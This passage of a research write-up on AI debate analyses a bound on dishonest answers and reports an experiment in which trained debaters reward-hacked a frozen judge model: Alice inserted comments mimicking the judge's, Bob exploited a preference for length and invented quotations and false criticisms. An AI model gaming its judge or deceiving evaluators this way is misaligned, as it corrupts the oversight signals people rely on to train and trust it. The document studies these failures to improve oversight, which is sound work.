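The sample was small, with 100 grade-school mathematics questions, five agent configurations (three language models, two of them also tested with a calculator) and one judge, GPT-4o mini. The gap in debate was only slightly larger than the gap with no arguments. In debate, more persuasive agents produced larger gaps, which is encouraging for stronger models. Consultancy did badly because the agent could persuade the judge to accept a false answer in conversation.

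This estimate differs from Δ in ways that mostly make it too large. Δ assumes an opponent who replies as well as possible, while these debaters were untrained models following instructions to argue for one side. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well current models can imitate a dishonest one. Δ is also the smallest gap on any question, while the benchmark averages over questions. Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work also measure the worst case.

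The average weakens the limit considerably. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so a question with gap g falls short of the maximum by 1 − g. Over the questions that Alice answers dishonestly, the gaps add up to at most α₁ + α₂ as a share of the pool, and the amounts by which they fall short of 1 add up to at most 1 minus the average gap. Each dishonest answer contributes exactly g + (1 − g) = 1 to these two sums, so

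γ ≤ (1 − average gap) + α₁ + α₂

If the gap is 0.70 on every question and each shortfall is 0.03, the limit on the share of dishonest answers is 0.06/0.70 = 8.6%. If 0.70 is only the average, the limit is 36%. In the worst case, Alice lies on 36% of the questions, each with a gap of about 0.17, and the gap on all the others is 1.

### What happens to the judge during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* shows how a judge's accuracy changes when debaters train against it. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both debaters, Alice and Bob, on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. By itself, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems, slightly more than the debating model did at the start of training, but the debating model soon overtook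 it.

Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest. In this game, the researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob and trained a model directly on the true answers.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Error rate |
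|---|---|---|
| Alice and judge only | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Debate | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| True answers as reward | 77.3% | 22.7% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training without Bob and training on the true answers. This estimate pools three runs without Bob, four with Bob and one on the true answers. The researchers warn that its statistical confidence is overstated because several answers to the same problem are not independent.

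The researchers consider the course of training more important than the peak. Without Bob, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak for many more steps. This stability matters when labels are missing, because trainers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop.

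The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one who guesses. If half of the answers are right and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong ones, the coefficient equals 2a − 1, where a is the judge's accuracy. This is also the payoff gap in the one-step contest described earlier, so a fall in the coefficient suggests that the gap is shrinking. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

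In early trials with no length limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers conclude that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply to Bob made accuracy with the weak judge nearly as high as in ordinary debate with the standard judge.

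Their experiments also give some idea of why Bob falls short. He learned to classify a frozen Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. So the model could recognise errors that it struggled to prove to the judge. This difficulty reduces the payoff gap if no argument would convince the judge, and adds to Bob's shortfall if a convincing argument exists that he hasn't found. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

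The paper describes mixed results from other 2026 work. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to mislead the judge with false criticisms. The paper suggests that the problems may have been too easy, since the untrained model could already solve and judge most of them. Gould and colleagues imitated training by choosing the best of several sampled arguments. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic in this way added little. Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

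### Measured values in the bound

The debate experiment provides enough numbers for a rough test of the inequality, though only one of its inputs comes from the experiment itself.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can't answer correctly | 22.7% | Measured, as the error rate after training on the true answers |
| Payoff gap | 0.70 | Borrowed from the benchmark, which used a different judge, easier questions and untrained debaters |
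| Each player's shortfall | 0.03 | Assumed |
| Questions the judge reliably gets wrong (β) | 0% | Assumed |

If the gap is 0.70 on every question, and Alice loses exactly that much when she fails to answer a question correctly, the limit is 22.7% + 8.6% = 31.3%. If 0.70 is only the average gap, the limit is 22.7% + 36% = 58.7%. The observed error rate under debate was 25.3%.

Most of the lower limit, which looks close to the observed rate, consists of questions that the model got wrong even when trained on the true answers. Without them, debate added about 2.6 percentage points of error, while the inequality allows 8.6 points with a uniform gap (about 3 times as much) and 36 points with an average gap (about 14 times as much). The limits also depend heavily on the guessed shortfalls. With a uniform gap, shortfalls of 0.01 each would give a limit of 25.6%, almost exactly the observed rate,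 and shortfalls of 0.1 each would give 51.3%.

Trainers can also run the calculation backwards, from the excess to the shortfalls. If β is zero and the gap is 0.70 everywhere, an excess of 2.6 points means the two shortfalls total at least 0.018. But a judge who reliably gets 2.6% of the questions wrong would produce the same excess with no shortfall. More training would reduce the error only in the first case, and the error rate alone doesn't show which case applies, even if every answer is labeled.
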